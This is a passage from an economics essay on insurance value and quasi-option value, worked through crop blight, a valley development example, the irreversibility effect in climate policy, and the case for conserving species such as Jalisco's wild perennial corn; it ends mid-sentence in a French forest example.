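Insurance value is the reduction in expected or feared loss from holding several things that do not all fail together. For example, a farmer who plants two varieties of wheat may lose less to a disease that attacks only one of them, even if the farmer learns nothing about the disease and makes no decision after it arrives.

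How much protection a second item gives depends on how often it fails along with the first. Suppose each of two items fails with probability q. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability q². At the other extreme, where one never fails without the other, both fail with probability q. The correlation ρ measures how far the real situation lies from independence towards that extreme, so

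Probability that both fail = q² + ρq(1 − q)

If q is 0.1, a single item fails one time in ten. With a second item and a correlation of 0, both fail one time in a hundred. With a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both fail is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, so the second item removes less than half of the risk. With a correlation of 1, that probability is 0.1, so the second item gives no protection.

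Whether this lowers the expected loss depends on what the items do. If a house has two pumps and either can keep the cellar dry, the cellar floods only if both fail. When the failures are independent, the second pump cuts the expected damage by 90 per cent.

The farmer's position is different, because half a field of healthy wheat cannot replace the other half. If each variety fails with probability 0.1, the expected loss is 10 per cent of the harvest, however the farmer divides the field and whether or not the failures are correlated. If the farmer plants half the field with each variety and they fail independently, the chance of losing everything falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, but there is now an 18 per cent chance of losing half. The farmer gains only if losing the whole harvest is more than twice as bad as losing half of it, which may well be true for a family that would go hungry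 or a business that would go bankrupt.

In 1970, a fungal disease called southern corn leaf blight destroyed about 15 per cent of US corn, at a cost of about $1 billion. The failures were correlated because of how companies produced hybrid seed. To cross two lines of corn, a grower has to stop the seed-bearing plants from pollinating themselves, which used to mean pulling off their tassels by hand. Breeders had found a type of corn, known as Texas cytoplasm, that made this unnecessary because it produced no working pollen. Plants inherit cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus, from the seed-bearing parent, so the hybrids had it too. By 1970 about 85 per cent of US corn was of this type.

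A new strain of the fungus produced a toxin to which Texas cytoplasm was unusually sensitive. Farmers had planted many different hybrids, but most of them had this cytoplasm. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences found in *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* (1972) that most other major American crops were also highly uniform and therefore vulnerable.

If the whole loss fell on the susceptible corn, that corn lost about 18 per cent of its yield. Planting half as much of it would have roughly halved the national loss even if the fungus had spread just as easily, and the fungus would probably have spread less. Farmers would have had this protection without knowing that the new strain existed.

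Breeders had also kept lines with ordinary cytoplasm. Once seed companies understood the cause of the epidemic, they went back to those lines and to removing tassels, and the blight receded after 1971. The stored lines could not save the corn already dying in 1970. They were valuable because people learned what was wrong while they could still change what they planted, which is the kind of benefit QOV measures.

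Ecologists have a theory of insurance that involves no decision-maker. In *Biodiversity and Ecosystem Productivity in a Fluctuating Environment*, Shigeo Yachi and Michel Loreau (1999) modelled how the number of species affects an ecosystem's output as conditions change. They found that having more species can make output steadier and can also raise its average, which they called the insurance hypothesis. The effects are stronger when species respond differently to the same conditions.

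Suppose one grass yields 10 in a wet year and 2 in a dry year, another does the reverse, and wet and dry years are equally common. A meadow of either grass alone averages 6. If the two always share the ground equally, the meadow yields 6 every year, so its output is steadier but no higher on average. If whichever grass suits the weather takes over, the meadow yields 10 every year. Two grasses that both grew better in wet years would bring neither benefit.

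The increase from 6 to 10 is calculated the same way as QOV, since it comes from having the better alternative each time. But a government has to find out what its valley is worth before it can choose, while in the meadow competition selects among the plants without anyone needing to know about them.

Planting additional varieties as insurance lowers income when they are less productive. Martin Weitzman (2000), in *Economic Profitability versus Ecological Entropy*, studied this trade-off in farming. In his model, concentrating on the most profitable crop raises income but also makes a new disease more likely to evolve to attack that crop. The probability of failure, q, therefore rises as more farmers plant the same crop. Each farmer keeps the extra profit from the popular crop but shares the extra risk with everyone else who grows it, so farmers acting separately will plant too little variety.

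Weitzman measured the variety of crops by their entropy, which is the sum of −p × ln(p) over all the crops, where p is each crop's share and ln is the natural logarithm. Entropy is 0 when there is only one crop, 0.33 when two crops have shares of 90 and 10 per cent, and 0.69 when they have equal shares. He proved that, in his model, entropy measures how well the whole crop system resists failure. A society can then decide how much profit to give up for greater resistance.

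The arguments for a hedge and for QOV have different premises. Justifying a hedge requires showing that the items do not fail together and that enough of them are in use when trouble comes. For QOV, the premises are that a loss would be irreversible, that useful information is on its way, and that people could still act on it. Old seed in a cold store may meet all three conditions for QOV without protecting this year's crop from blight, because the seed is not in use.

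## When the prospect of learning favours waiting and when it does not

In the valley example, waiting is worth $58 million and developing now is worth $50 million, so the government should wait. But the example relies on several convenient assumptions. The ecologists report whatever the government does, the chance to develop stays open, the choice is between developing the whole valley and none of it, and whoever decides in the second period acts sensibly on the findings. The rule that uncertainty means waiting depends on all of these assumptions, and any of them can fail.

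In *Global Warming, Irreversibility And Learning*, Ulph and Ulph put uncertainty, learning and irreversibility into an empirical climate model. For most of the parameter values they tried, the prospect of better information about the damage from warming was a reason to cut emissions less now. They noted that many policy advisers seemed to believe it was a reason to cut emissions more.

### When only development reveals the facts

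Suppose nobody can find out what the valley is worth by studying it from outside. The facts emerge only if the government develops a tenth of the valley and sees what happens. With dependent learning of this kind, a government that develops nothing now learns nothing, and waiting is worth 40. A pilot project earns a tenth of the value of full development and leaves nine tenths of the valley for an informed decision:

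0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 58 = 57.2

The pilot is better than developing everything (50) or waiting without learning (40). Freeman, and independently Miller and Lad, made the general point in 1984 that leaving the whole place untouched in order to learn is a mistake if information comes only from development.

This can mean more or less development than there would have been without learning. An uninformed government would have developed the whole valley, so the pilot spares nine tenths of it. If developing lost 5 in the first period instead of gaining 10, an uninformed government would leave the valley alone, because preserving it would be worth 40 and developing it 35. The pilot would then be worth 0.1 × 35 + 0.9 × 58 = 55.7, so the prospect of learning would lead the government to develop a tenth of the valley.

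How much development it takes to learn matters a great deal. Freeman assumed that any amount, however small, reveals everything. On that assumption the pilot should be as small as possible, and one covering a hundredth of the valley would be worth 57.92. But suppose that developing a share d of the valley gives only a probability d of learning its value. The plan is then worth

50d + (1 − d)(40 + 18d)

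This is largest, at 50.9, when d is about 0.78. The government would develop more than three quarters of the valley to learn what to do with the rest, and would end up barely better off than if it had developed all of it.

Fisher and Hanemann accepted Freeman's logic but disputed how often it applies. Their example of true dependent learning was oil off the coast of California, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a structure under the seabed holds commercial quantities of oil. The uncertainty there is about the benefits of development. In most conservation decisions, it is about the environmental costs of development or the benefits of preservation, and scientists usually resolve it through research. Biologists can test the medicinal properties of native plants without clearing their habitat. Even if a plan to develop the land prompts this research, the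 information does not come from the development itself.

The reply is persuasive for species, with two reservations. First, Fisher and Hanemann conceded that independent learning requires money and planning for research, so the government has no reason to wait if nobody pays the ecologists. Second, some ecological facts can be learned only by causing damage. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, point out that felling a few trees provides little information about whether a species will die out, while felling a larger part of the forest provides more.

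Attanasi and Montesano also studied the case where information can come from both waiting and developing. If the ecologists in the valley have only an even chance of reporting, waiting is worth 40 + 0.5 × 18 = 49, so the government develops everything for 50. But if developing a share d raises the chance of learning from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.5d, the best plan is to develop about 56 per cent of the valley, which is worth 51.8. Being able to learn by developing therefore keeps 44 per cent of the valley undeveloped. It has the opposite effect when the ecologists are slightly more reliable. If their chance of reporting is 60 per cent and development can add up to 40 percentage points to it, the government develops 44 per cent of a valley it would otherwise have left alone.

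Sometimes the reversible action is also a way to learn. *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* considers people who doubt that human emissions cause warming and want to know more before acting. Cutting emissions would generate evidence about the cause. Raising them would too, but that would be irreversible. The paper concludes that sceptics have a reason to support cuts, and in some cases deeper cuts than believers would choose.

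### When waiting also closes off a choice

A government that preserves a place may not be able to develop it later, although Krutilla's case for caution assumed that it could. Suppose the only company able to develop the valley will leave for good if the government refuses it this year. Waiting then means preserving the valley permanently, which is worth 37. The ecologists will still report, but the government will have no decision left to make, so QOV is zero. Developing now is worth 50, so the government should do that.

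If the company may or may not leave, the answer depends on the probability s that it is still there in the second period. Waiting is worth 58s + 37(1 − s), which exceeds 50 only if s is more than 0.62.

Development may also be reversible. Suppose the government could restore the valley later for $20 million. It could develop now, collect $10 million, and restore the valley if it proved to be worth $100 million. In millions of dollars, that plan is worth 10 + 0.3 × (100 − 20) + 0.7 × 40 = 62, more than the 58 from waiting. The government should wait only if restoration would cost more than about $33 million.

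Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, studied restoration when the government can choose how much of a resource to use. He found that if each unit costs the same to restore, expecting more information has no consistent effect on how much to use at first. It increases the best initial amount when that amount is small and reduces it when it is large. He suggested that this might explain why serious scholars had reached opposite conclusions about greenhouse gases.

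When changing course is costly in both directions, the prospect of learning can change the decision from waiting to developing now. Suppose developing the valley now loses 5 in the first period. Restoring it later would cost 20, and delaying development would also add 20 to its cost.

| | Without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 35 | 47 |
| Wait | 37 | 44 |

The prospect of learning changes the government's choice from waiting to developing, because the findings are worth more if it has already developed. If it has developed and the valley proves to be worth 100, it restores the valley and gets 80 instead of 40, an expected gain of 0.3 × 40 = 12. If it has waited, it uses the findings only if the valley proves to be worth 10. It then develops late and gets 20 instead of 10, an expected gain of 0.7 × 10 = 7.

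Adopting an environmental rule often risks an irreversible loss, and so does delaying it. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) explains that a rule may force coal-burning power companies to install scrubbers, which clean their exhaust gases, and that the companies cannot recover the money if the pollution turns out to be harmless. This is a reason to delay the rule, but the pollution may also do permanent damage, which is a reason to adopt it at once.

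Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analysed the tension between irreversible pollution and the sunk costs of reducing it. Pindyck describes an earlier model of Kolstad's in which pollution accumulates permanently. If cutting emissions involves no sunk cost, faster learning means lower emissions today, as Arrow and Fisher would have predicted. If part of the cost is sunk, faster learning can either lower or raise emissions today.

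Pindyck's own model shows how large the reason for delay can be. Without uncertainty, society should adopt a policy as soon as the present value of the damage it prevents equals its cost. With uncertainty, the damage has to reach γ/(γ − 1) times the cost, where

γ = ½ − α/σ² + √[(α/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ²]

Here r is the discount rate, α is the expected annual growth in the harm done by a given amount of pollution, and σ is the volatility of that harm. If r is 4 per cent, α is zero and σ is 20 per cent, then γ is 2, and society should not act until the damage is twice the cost. If volatility is 10 per cent, it should act when the damage is about 1.4 times the cost. In this simple version, an extra tonne does the same harm regardless of how much pollution has already built up, so emitting today does not change later choices. Only the sunk cost of the policy creates a reason to wait.

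Choosing prevention that is easier to abandon can ease the conflict. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, which models greenhouse gases and learning about the damage they do, suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one.

### When the choice is a matter of degree

The choices that Arrow, Fisher and Henry analysed came out as all or nothing, but many real choices are about how much to build, burn or save. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) supplied the standard method for analysing such choices.

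In the valley example, let p be the probability, on the evidence so far, that the valley is worth 100. Its average worth is then 10 + 90p, while development is worth 40. Having the valley intact in the second period therefore adds 90p − 30 if that is positive, and nothing otherwise. At today's p of 0.3, it adds nothing. After the ecologists report, it will add 60 if p is 1 and nothing if p is 0. The average is 0.3 × 60 = 18, which is the QOV.

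Information raised the average because it spread the government's beliefs towards the extremes, and the graph of the added value against p bends upwards. Epstein's theorem generalises this using a graph of how much one more unit of today's choice would add to the best result available later, for each possible belief. If the graph bends upwards (is convex), the prospect of better information favours choosing more today, and if it bends downwards (is concave), choosing less. If it does neither, some information will favour choosing more and some less.

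Epstein applied the test to several problems, including two whose results fit the slogan. In one, a planner can pave farmland for highways now or later, but can never turn a highway back into a farm. The more the planner expects to learn, the less land they should pave now. In the other, a manufacturer can order machines early at a low price or later at a higher one, and orders fewer early if it expects to learn more.

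In his savings problem, the prospect of learning need not favour waiting. A person divides a fixed amount of wealth among three periods. Spending is irreversible, and the return on savings carried from the second period to the third is uncertain. Expecting to learn about that return before the second decision gives the person a reason to save more now, so as to have more money to use well when the information arrives. But the information also makes the future better on average, which is a reason to save less for it and spend more today.

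Which motive is stronger depends on the person's relative risk aversion, a measure of how much they dislike risks that are proportional to their wealth. Suppose the uncertain investment will either quadruple the money or lose three quarters of it, with equal probability, and first-period savings earn no interest. Someone with a relative risk aversion of 0.5 saves 71.9 per cent of their wealth in the first period if they will learn nothing, and 73.8 per cent if they will learn the return in time. Someone with a relative risk aversion of 2 saves 71.1 per cent without learning and 70.3 per cent with it. If relative risk aversion is 1, learning does not change how much the person saves.

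In the savings problem, unlike the valley, today's choice affects how much the person will have to live on later as well as which choices remain. Accumulating pollution has the same feature, and Ulph and Ulph found that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, took up that case and asked whether economics supports the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration states the principle this way: a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In their model, people consume something that may prove toxic, and the damage depends on total consumption over two periods. Scientists report on the toxicity between the two periods.

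The prospect of better science has two opposing effects on consumption today. People will be able to adapt to the findings, so they can expect to be better off later and have less need to hold back now. But adapting will also make their later consumption vary more with the findings, and this extra risk gives them a reason to hold back.

The balance depends on two properties of v(c), the satisfaction people get from an amount of consumption c:

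Absolute risk aversion A = −v″(c)/v′(c)

Absolute prudence P = −v‴(c)/v″(c)

Here v′ is the extra satisfaction from one more unit of consumption, v″ is the rate at which v′ changes as consumption rises, and v‴ is the rate at which v″ changes. Risk aversion determines how much people would pay to avoid a gamble, and prudence determines how much more they save when the future becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues found that the prospect of better science justifies consuming less today only if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion, P > 2A.

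This condition is demanding. If relative risk aversion is a constant γ (not Pindyck's γ), then A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c, so the condition holds only when γ is less than 1, the same threshold as in Epstein's savings problem. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ ranging from 0.1 to 100, so the evidence does not settle the direction of the effect. The condition is also sufficient only when the risk is small or has only two possible outcomes, or when v belongs to a particular family of functions. In other cases, better information can work in either direction.

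Their simulations show how much the effect of better evidence can depend on v. Each unit consumed does damage of either 1.15 or 0.8 units, and the scientific evidence ranges from useless to right 70 per cent of the time. With a square-root function, for which γ is 0.5, the best evidence reduces first-period consumption from 10 to 4. If people cannot remove the toxic stock later, consumption falls to less than 2. With γ = 2, better evidence raises consumption if people can remove the stock. If they cannot, better evidence sometimes lowers consumption slightly and sometimes raises it.

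None of this affects the original valley, where the government is indifferent to risk and chooses between all and nothing.

### How widely the effect holds

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, thought economists had become too pessimistic about the irreversibility effect, in which expected learning favours committing less now. They argued that conditions such as P > 2A are sufficient but not necessary, so the effect may still occur when those conditions are not met.

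Narain and colleagues also reinterpreted one of Epstein's awkward cases, in which a firm buys machinery before it knows the price of its product and hires workers after learning something about the price. Epstein had found that the prospect of information sometimes leads the firm to buy more machinery and sometimes less. Narain and colleagues replied that buying less machinery is not always the more flexible choice. A firm with few machines can vary its output more if workers can easily replace machines, but a firm with many machines can vary it more if they cannot. The prospect of information favoured the more flexible choice in both situations, if flexibility is measured by the range of output the firm can reach.

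They accepted two real failures. In the first, benefits rise, fall and rise again as use of the resource increases, which they considered unusual. The second was the savings problem, which they traced through simulations to people's reluctance to let consumption vary from one period to the next, not to risk aversion as such. *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking*, the journal version of their work, keeps this exception.

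In *Option Value and Flexibility*, Salanié and Treich (2009) studied when better information pushes a first decision in the same direction whatever the decision maker initially believes. They wrote that "ambiguity is the rule", having proved that this happens only for a narrow class of payoffs.

The disagreement is partly about which question to ask. A condition can be necessary for a rule that covers every possible set of beliefs without being necessary in a particular case. Narain and colleagues are therefore right that the effect may still hold for a given forest or firm when the condition fails. Salanié and Treich are also right that an analyst must then work out the case rather than assume the effect.

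Salanié and Treich's forest example shows how much the general rule depends on its assumptions. A government decides how much of a forest to fell now without knowing the forest's ecological value, and it can fell more later. In Arrow and Fisher's version, it can never replant, which Salanié and Treich treat as an infinite cost of replanting and no cost of further felling. When they used adjustment costs that rise smoothly instead, whether the prospect of learning favoured waiting depended on third derivatives of the cost function, which a forester is unlikely to know.

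They also questioned the idea that learning favours flexibility. A decision maker who expects to be well informed also expects to make fewer mistakes, and can therefore accept a first step that makes each mistake more harmful. The idea is most reliable when the loss is close to absolute and the choice is close to all or nothing. Extinction meets these conditions better than most pollution does.

### Who decides later

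A later government may not share the current government's aims or understand the evidence, but every calculation so far has assumed that whoever makes the second decision will do both.

If the later government ignores the ecologists and follows the old averages, it develops the valley whatever they find. Waiting is then worth 40, and QOV is zero even though the research was perfect. If it misreads the findings, it develops the valley when it is worth 100 and keeps it when it is worth 10. Waiting is worth

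0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 10 = 19

This is less than developing now (50) or preserving the valley permanently (37). Free information cannot harm a decision maker who can ignore it, but it can harm people who have left the decision to someone else.

Today's government therefore needs some confidence in its successor. If an incompetent successor would ignore the evidence, waiting is better than developing now only if the chance of a competent one exceeds 56 per cent. If an incompetent successor would misread the evidence, the chance has to exceed 79 per cent. Gollier and colleagues suggest that the precautionary principle may be a safeguard against opportunistic decision makers whom society cannot monitor properly. If so, its purpose would be to limit officials' discretion, whereas QOV is a reason to leave them some.

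Longtermists, who give great moral weight to effects on the distant future, disagree about the same point on a much larger scale. Human extinction would be irreversible, while a civilisation that survives can keep learning what is worth pursuing. Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that people today may be deeply confused about what is valuable, so there is great option value in preserving, and ideally improving, humanity's ability to recognise value and steer towards it.

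Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz replied to this kind of argument in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018). They agreed that leaving a decision to wiser successors has option value. But they thought most of the expected future harm lies in outcomes controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would choose worse than people could today. They concluded that preventing extinction has little option value, and defended it mainly on other grounds.

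Their objection is about when successors fail as well as how often. Suppose the valley's later government decides correctly 70 per cent of the time. If its errors are unrelated to the valley's value, waiting is worth 46.3. If it errs exactly when the valley is worth 100, it is right just as often but always develops the valley, so waiting is worth 40, the same as if nobody had learned anything.

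## The argument for conserving species, premise by premise

Conservationists who appeal to quasi-option value usually have extinction in mind, because few losses are as final. Written out in full, their argument has six premises:

1. Extinction is irreversible.
2. Nobody knows what a species will be worth in future.
3. Research will reveal some of that worth in time for people to use it.
4. The research does not require destroying the species.
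5. If a species proves useless, people can give it up later.
6. Keeping it in the meantime costs less than the option is worth.

The conclusion is that people should keep the species for now, which is weaker than saying they should keep it for ever. Hanemann (1988), in *Economics and the Preservation of Biodiversity*, drew the practical lesson that decision makers who disregard future information will systematically undervalue conservation programmes. The first five premises give a reason to think the option is worth something, but the sixth requires a numerical estimate.

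### The perennial corn calculation

Fisher and Hanemann produced such a number for the wild corn of Jalisco, a QOV of $0.328 billion. In their simplified US corn market, with x for billions of bushels a year and p for the price in dollars per bushel, the two curves are

Demand: x = 23.7 − 8.6p

Supply: x = −420 + 213.2p

These give a price of about $2.00 and a harvest of 6.5 billion bushels. Below $1.97, farmers would grow no corn. Fisher and Hanemann represented the saving from a perennial crop by replacing 420 with a smaller number, θ. In their best case, θ is 266.5, and farmers would start growing corn at $1.25. The market would then settle at $1.31 and 12.4 billion bushels. The benefit is the area between the old and new supply curves, up to the demand curve, or $6.82 billion a year.

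They assume θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 266.5 and 880.5. The new crop is cheaper than the old one only if θ is below 420, so the chance of any benefit is 25 per cent. The average benefit over the whole range is $0.763 billion. They let the benefit of development range from a loss of $0.778 billion to a gain of $7 billion, which gives a 90 per cent chance of a gain and an average of $3.111 billion.

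A planner who expects to learn nothing will develop the land, because the expected value of development, $3.111 billion, is more than the wild plant's $0.763 billion. A planner who learns both values before deciding will keep the land whenever the wild plant turns out to be worth more, which happens about one time in five if the two values are independent. The average gain from changing the decision in those cases is the QOV of $0.328 billion.

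About $299 million of that total comes from cases in which the new crop succeeds and is worth more than development. The other $29 million comes from cases in which the crop fails but the planner learns that development would lose money. That $29 million would exist even if no rare plant grew on the mountainside.

Only the supply and demand curves come from data. Fisher and Hanemann assumed the $1.25 price, the 25 and 90 per cent chances, and the $7 billion ceiling. They also assumed that every value in each range is equally likely. They counted only one year's benefits and did not discount them. Their best case requires people to buy almost twice as much corn as before.

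The assumed chance of success matters most. If it were 1 per cent instead of 25, the part of the QOV that comes from a successful crop would fall from $299 million to $12 million.

Other estimates for the same plant are larger because they measure what it could be worth, not its QOV. Fisher and Krutilla had earlier multiplied seed and preparation costs of $150 a hectare by the 28 million hectares of US corn to estimate savings of about $4 billion a year if breeders succeeded. In the same volume as Hanemann's essay, the philosopher Bryan Norton gave a best-case value for the grass of $6.82 billion a year, which is 21 times the QOV.

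### Can people undo an extinction?

Seed banks pose the simplest challenge to the first premise. If breeders can get what they need from a seed bank, they do not need the habitat where the plants grow. Maier (2012), in *Theories of Biodiversity Value*, thinks that seed banks and similar stores serve quite well for the wild plants that breeders may want. He notes that Kew Gardens expected its Millennium Seed Bank to hold a quarter of all wild plant species by 2020.

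Storing seed can remove much of the QOV. Suppose stored seed gives an 80 per cent chance of breeding the perennial corn just as well after the land is cleared. The QOV of keeping the land then falls from $328 million to about $97 million, because in most cases the planner can have both the development and the crop.

This is awkward for the argument, since its best example, a wild relative of a crop, is also one of the easiest things to store. Other species are harder to store. The seeds of many rainforest trees die when they dry out, so an ordinary seed bank cannot hold them. Nobody can store an uncollected species, and a few samples contain less variety than a living population. Fisher and Hanemann similarly pointed out that a single specimen of the corn would have offered breeders poorer prospects.

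For animals, the equivalent is frozen tissue. In 2020, American scientists cloned a black-footed ferret from cells that a San Diego laboratory had frozen in 1988. The species still had living members, and a domestic ferret carried the clone. Persson (2016), in *Option value, substitutable species and ecosystem services*, explains why a species with no living members is much harder to bring back. Scientists need preserved DNA and usually a close relative to act as surrogate mother. Some animals learn part of their behaviour from their elders, and that knowledge disappears with the last generation. The habitat may also be gone, or another species may have taken the lost species' place in it. Even returning living species to areas they have disappeared from is expensive and often fails.

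Persson wrote that no attempt to resurrect an extinct species had succeeded. In April 2025, the US company Colossal Biosciences announced the birth of three pups that it called dire wolves, after a species that died out more than 10,000 years ago. Its scientists had made 20 edits to 14 genes in the cells of grey wolves. The company has similar projects for the mammoth, the dodo and the thylacine, a marsupial predator from Tasmania.

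The pups are grey wolves with a few dire wolf traits. Such editing reproduces features that scientists already know they want, but the conservation argument concerns uses that nobody has discovered yet. Some philosophers would add that even a perfect copy would not be the same species, because a species is a line of descent. That matters to anyone who values the species for its own sake, but Persson accepts that the copy would serve a breeder or an ecosystem just as well.

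A reasonable version of the first premise is therefore that extinction is irreversible for most species at any cost people are likely to pay. The premise is weakest for plants whose seeds survive drying and freezing, if someone has stored enough of them.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Anything might prove useful, so if a species deserves protection for that reason, everything does. A heap of mine waste, for example, could contain a mineral that some future industry will need. An argument for protecting everything gives no guidance, since protecting one thing usually means giving up another.

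The requirement that the loss be irreversible excludes most of the unwanted cases. The mine waste will still exist if someone moves it. Persson compares a species with ten new models of car and points out that a company that decides not to make a car this year can make it later. The requirement that we learn more about the object excludes other cases, because an object that nobody will ever study has no QOV.

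A very large number of species still remain, and the mere possibility that a species will prove useful does not make it valuable as an option. Maier argues that past experience gives little reason for optimism about an average species. People cultivate about 7,000 of some 320,000 plant species, or roughly 2 per cent, and keep perhaps 40 species of livestock out of more than 9 million kinds of animal. Most of these useful species would survive a general decline in biodiversity because farmers look after them. Maier concludes that on economic grounds it is hardly ever worth saving a species, even at minimal cost.

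His figures undercount use because they leave out timber, fish, medicines and the ecological roles of wild species. But they show that the 25 per cent chance in the corn calculation does not apply to species in general. Botanists already knew that the plant was a perennial relative of one of the world's main crops. If a beetle from the same mountains had one chance in 10,000 of being equally valuable, the same arithmetic would value the option at about $120,000. Economists have estimated such odds more carefully from the search for new drugs.

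Norton had a different worry about the second premise. He thought people know too little to calculate a species' value. An analyst would have to identify the species, guess its uses, put a price on each, and estimate when someone might discover them. By his account, scientists had named only about 15 per cent of species. Species also depend on one another. In the dry season, other animals in the Florida Everglades drink from hollows that alligators make, so part of those animals' value belongs to the alligator. Norton thought "uncertainty" was too weak a word for this much ignorance.

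In *What Is Biodiversity?* (2008), the philosophers James Maclaurin and Kim Sterelny made option value the basis for valuing biodiversity. Maier replied that they had conflated Weisbrod option value with QOV, and had treated Weisbrod option value as a premium that people would always pay, although economists had shown that it can be negative. He is right on both points, but the second does not apply to QOV, which cannot be negative when the learning is independent.

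Maier also mocks them for suggesting that QOV requires some ignorance, but not too much. Their suggestion is roughly right, because QOV is zero both when people already know what a species is worth and when they can never find out.

Maier also objects that food and medicine come from particular species, not from diversity. This is true once people have discovered which species are useful, but before then nobody knows which to keep, so keeping many improves the chance of keeping the right one. Diversity is then valuable as a means, and its value depends on how likely the preserved species are to include something useful that people could not get elsewhere.

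### Will research come in time, and can it spare the species?

The Jalisco plant shows that searching can be worthwhile, but that the benefits can be slow to arrive. Botanists found the plant in 1977, and farmers still sow corn every year. Discounting reduces the value of any discovery that takes decades to produce benefits.

Species may also disappear faster than anyone can study them. In 1983, Fisher and Krutilla cited biologists who thought 1,000 species were dying out each year and a million might be gone by 2000. They called these numbers "highly conjectural", and most of the species had no name. Norton saw no hope of working out how the species in a tropical forest depend on one another before people destroyed the forest.

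The third premise can hold even if research sometimes fails. If the findings about the corn and the land have only a one-in-ten chance of arriving before the next decision, the QOV is a tenth as large, or $33 million. Conservation can improve those odds by giving researchers more time.

As for the fourth premise, biologists can usually examine a species without wiping it out. But Maier notes that scientists could learn a great deal about extinction by watching one happen, including how surviving species adapt and whether relationships that look permanent only happen to hold now. He does not propose exterminating species for this purpose.

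The exception weakens the argument only slightly. Scientists mostly learn about extinction in general this way, and enough species are already dying out for them to study it. To learn what one species contributes to its surroundings, they can remove it from a small plot and let it return from outside.

### Can people give a species up later?

The fifth premise makes conservation the reversible choice. If it is false, keeping a species may be as hard to undo as losing it.

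Pests and pathogens are the obvious difficulty. Maier cites an estimate that parasitic species outnumber free-living ones by four to one, so a policy of saving as many species as possible would mostly save parasites. Some of these are useful, such as the wasps that pollinate figs, but others could do irreversible harm.

Smallpox is the hardest case. Vaccination had ended its spread by 1980, but one American and one Russian laboratory kept samples, and scientists have argued ever since about whether to destroy them. The option argument seems to favour keeping the samples, because they may help researchers develop drugs and vaccines, and the laboratories can destroy them later. But an escape might also be permanent. If an escape would cost the world $1 trillion and had a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss would be $100 million a year, and the research would have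 to be worth more than that to justify keeping the samples.

Few endangered species carry this kind of risk. A plant that grows on only one mountain range is unlikely to spread across the world, and pests that thrive among people are seldom in danger of extinction. The Guinea worm is an exception, because health workers have nearly eradicated it, and hardly anyone wants to save it for its option value.

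A subtler problem is knowing when to stop looking for uses. No search can prove that a species is useless, because a later one might find a use. If people must prove a species useless before giving it up, they will have to wait forever, and the argument for delay becomes an argument for permanent protection.

The solution is to act on the odds. Suppose a plant has a 25 per cent chance of having a valuable use, and a thorough search would find any such use 80 per cent of the time. The chance that the use exists falls to 6 per cent after one failed search and to about 1 per cent after a second. At some point the remaining option is worth less than the cost of keeping the plant, and a government that relied only on this argument should stop conserving it.

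### What does keeping a species cost?

The sixth premise depends most on the species. Preserving a rare orchid may mean fencing a meadow. In Maier's examples, preserving polar bears would require reversing global warming, and preserving right whales would require ships to slow down or change course. He thinks the chance of some future benefit from one more species is negligible compared with such costs.

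That comparison is unfair in the case of the bear. People would gain from a cooler climate in many other ways, so only the cost of any extra effort to save the bear should count against saving it. Costs are also easier to justify when one reserve protects thousands of species, and most species would have to be saved this way. Fisher and Krutilla observed that the main threat to species is habitat loss, not hunting or harvesting.

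Most of that habitat is in the tropics, and the people who would lose from its protection are often poor. When Fisher and Krutilla wrote, farmers and gatherers of firewood were clearing 1 to 2 per cent of the world's moist tropical forest each year. Protecting the forest would have deprived them of land and fuel, while most of the benefits would have gone to farming, industry and medicine in rich countries. Hanemann compared an economist from a rich country recommending conservation to "an aging rake urging chastity on a young man". He thought rich countries should pay for the protection.

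Even if the total benefits of saving a forest exceed the total costs, that does not determine who should bear the costs. The people who live near the forest may end up worse off, and they may then clear it anyway.

#### When another species could do the same job

An option is worth less if there are others like it. Persson reports an estimate that an ecosystem can lose 20 to 50 per cent of its species before the loss threatens the whole. If several kinds of bee pollinate a crop, it may seem safe for a developer to destroy one of them.

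Persson replies that having substitutes is itself valuable. When overfishing made cod scarce, shoppers could switch to other fish, and he takes this to show that they were lucky to have the choice. He also argues against ranking the alternatives by how useful they are today, because conditions change and the second-best pollinator may become the best.

Persson also considers the argument that money keeps more options open than any species can. A fisherman who sells the last cod can spend the money on almost anything, but nobody can buy cod again, so there is one less thing that everyone's money can buy. Persson concludes that even a substitutable species will usually be worth more than the projects that threaten it, because species support the food supply and people need to survive to enjoy anything else.

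The last step goes too far, because even if pollination is essential, each pollinator need not be. If each kind of bee fails independently one year in ten, losing one of two kinds raises the risk of having no pollination from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, but losing one of six raises it only from one in a million to one in 100,000. Persson's "option value" is also closer to insurance value than to QOV, because a second kind of bee protects the crop whether or not anyone learns anything.

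His evidence does support the more modest claim that substitutes can disappear together, and that people who count them today may overestimate how many will be left when they need one. He cites a study of bees in Illinois over 120 years, in which species that fed on many kinds of flower fared better than specialists but also declined.

### An estimate from a French forest

Applied estimates of QOV are rare. *Economics of species change subject to risk of climate change* (Brunette, Costa and Lecocq, 2013) estimates it for the Black Mountain in southern France, where foresters may replace Norway spruce with Douglas-fir. Spruce regrows by itself after felling and needs only €597 of clearing per hectare, but drought kills it. Douglas-fir tolerates drought better but costs €2,132 per hectare to plant. Nobody knows how badly warming will harm the spruce. In the study's bad case, the final harvest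 falls by 80 per cent.

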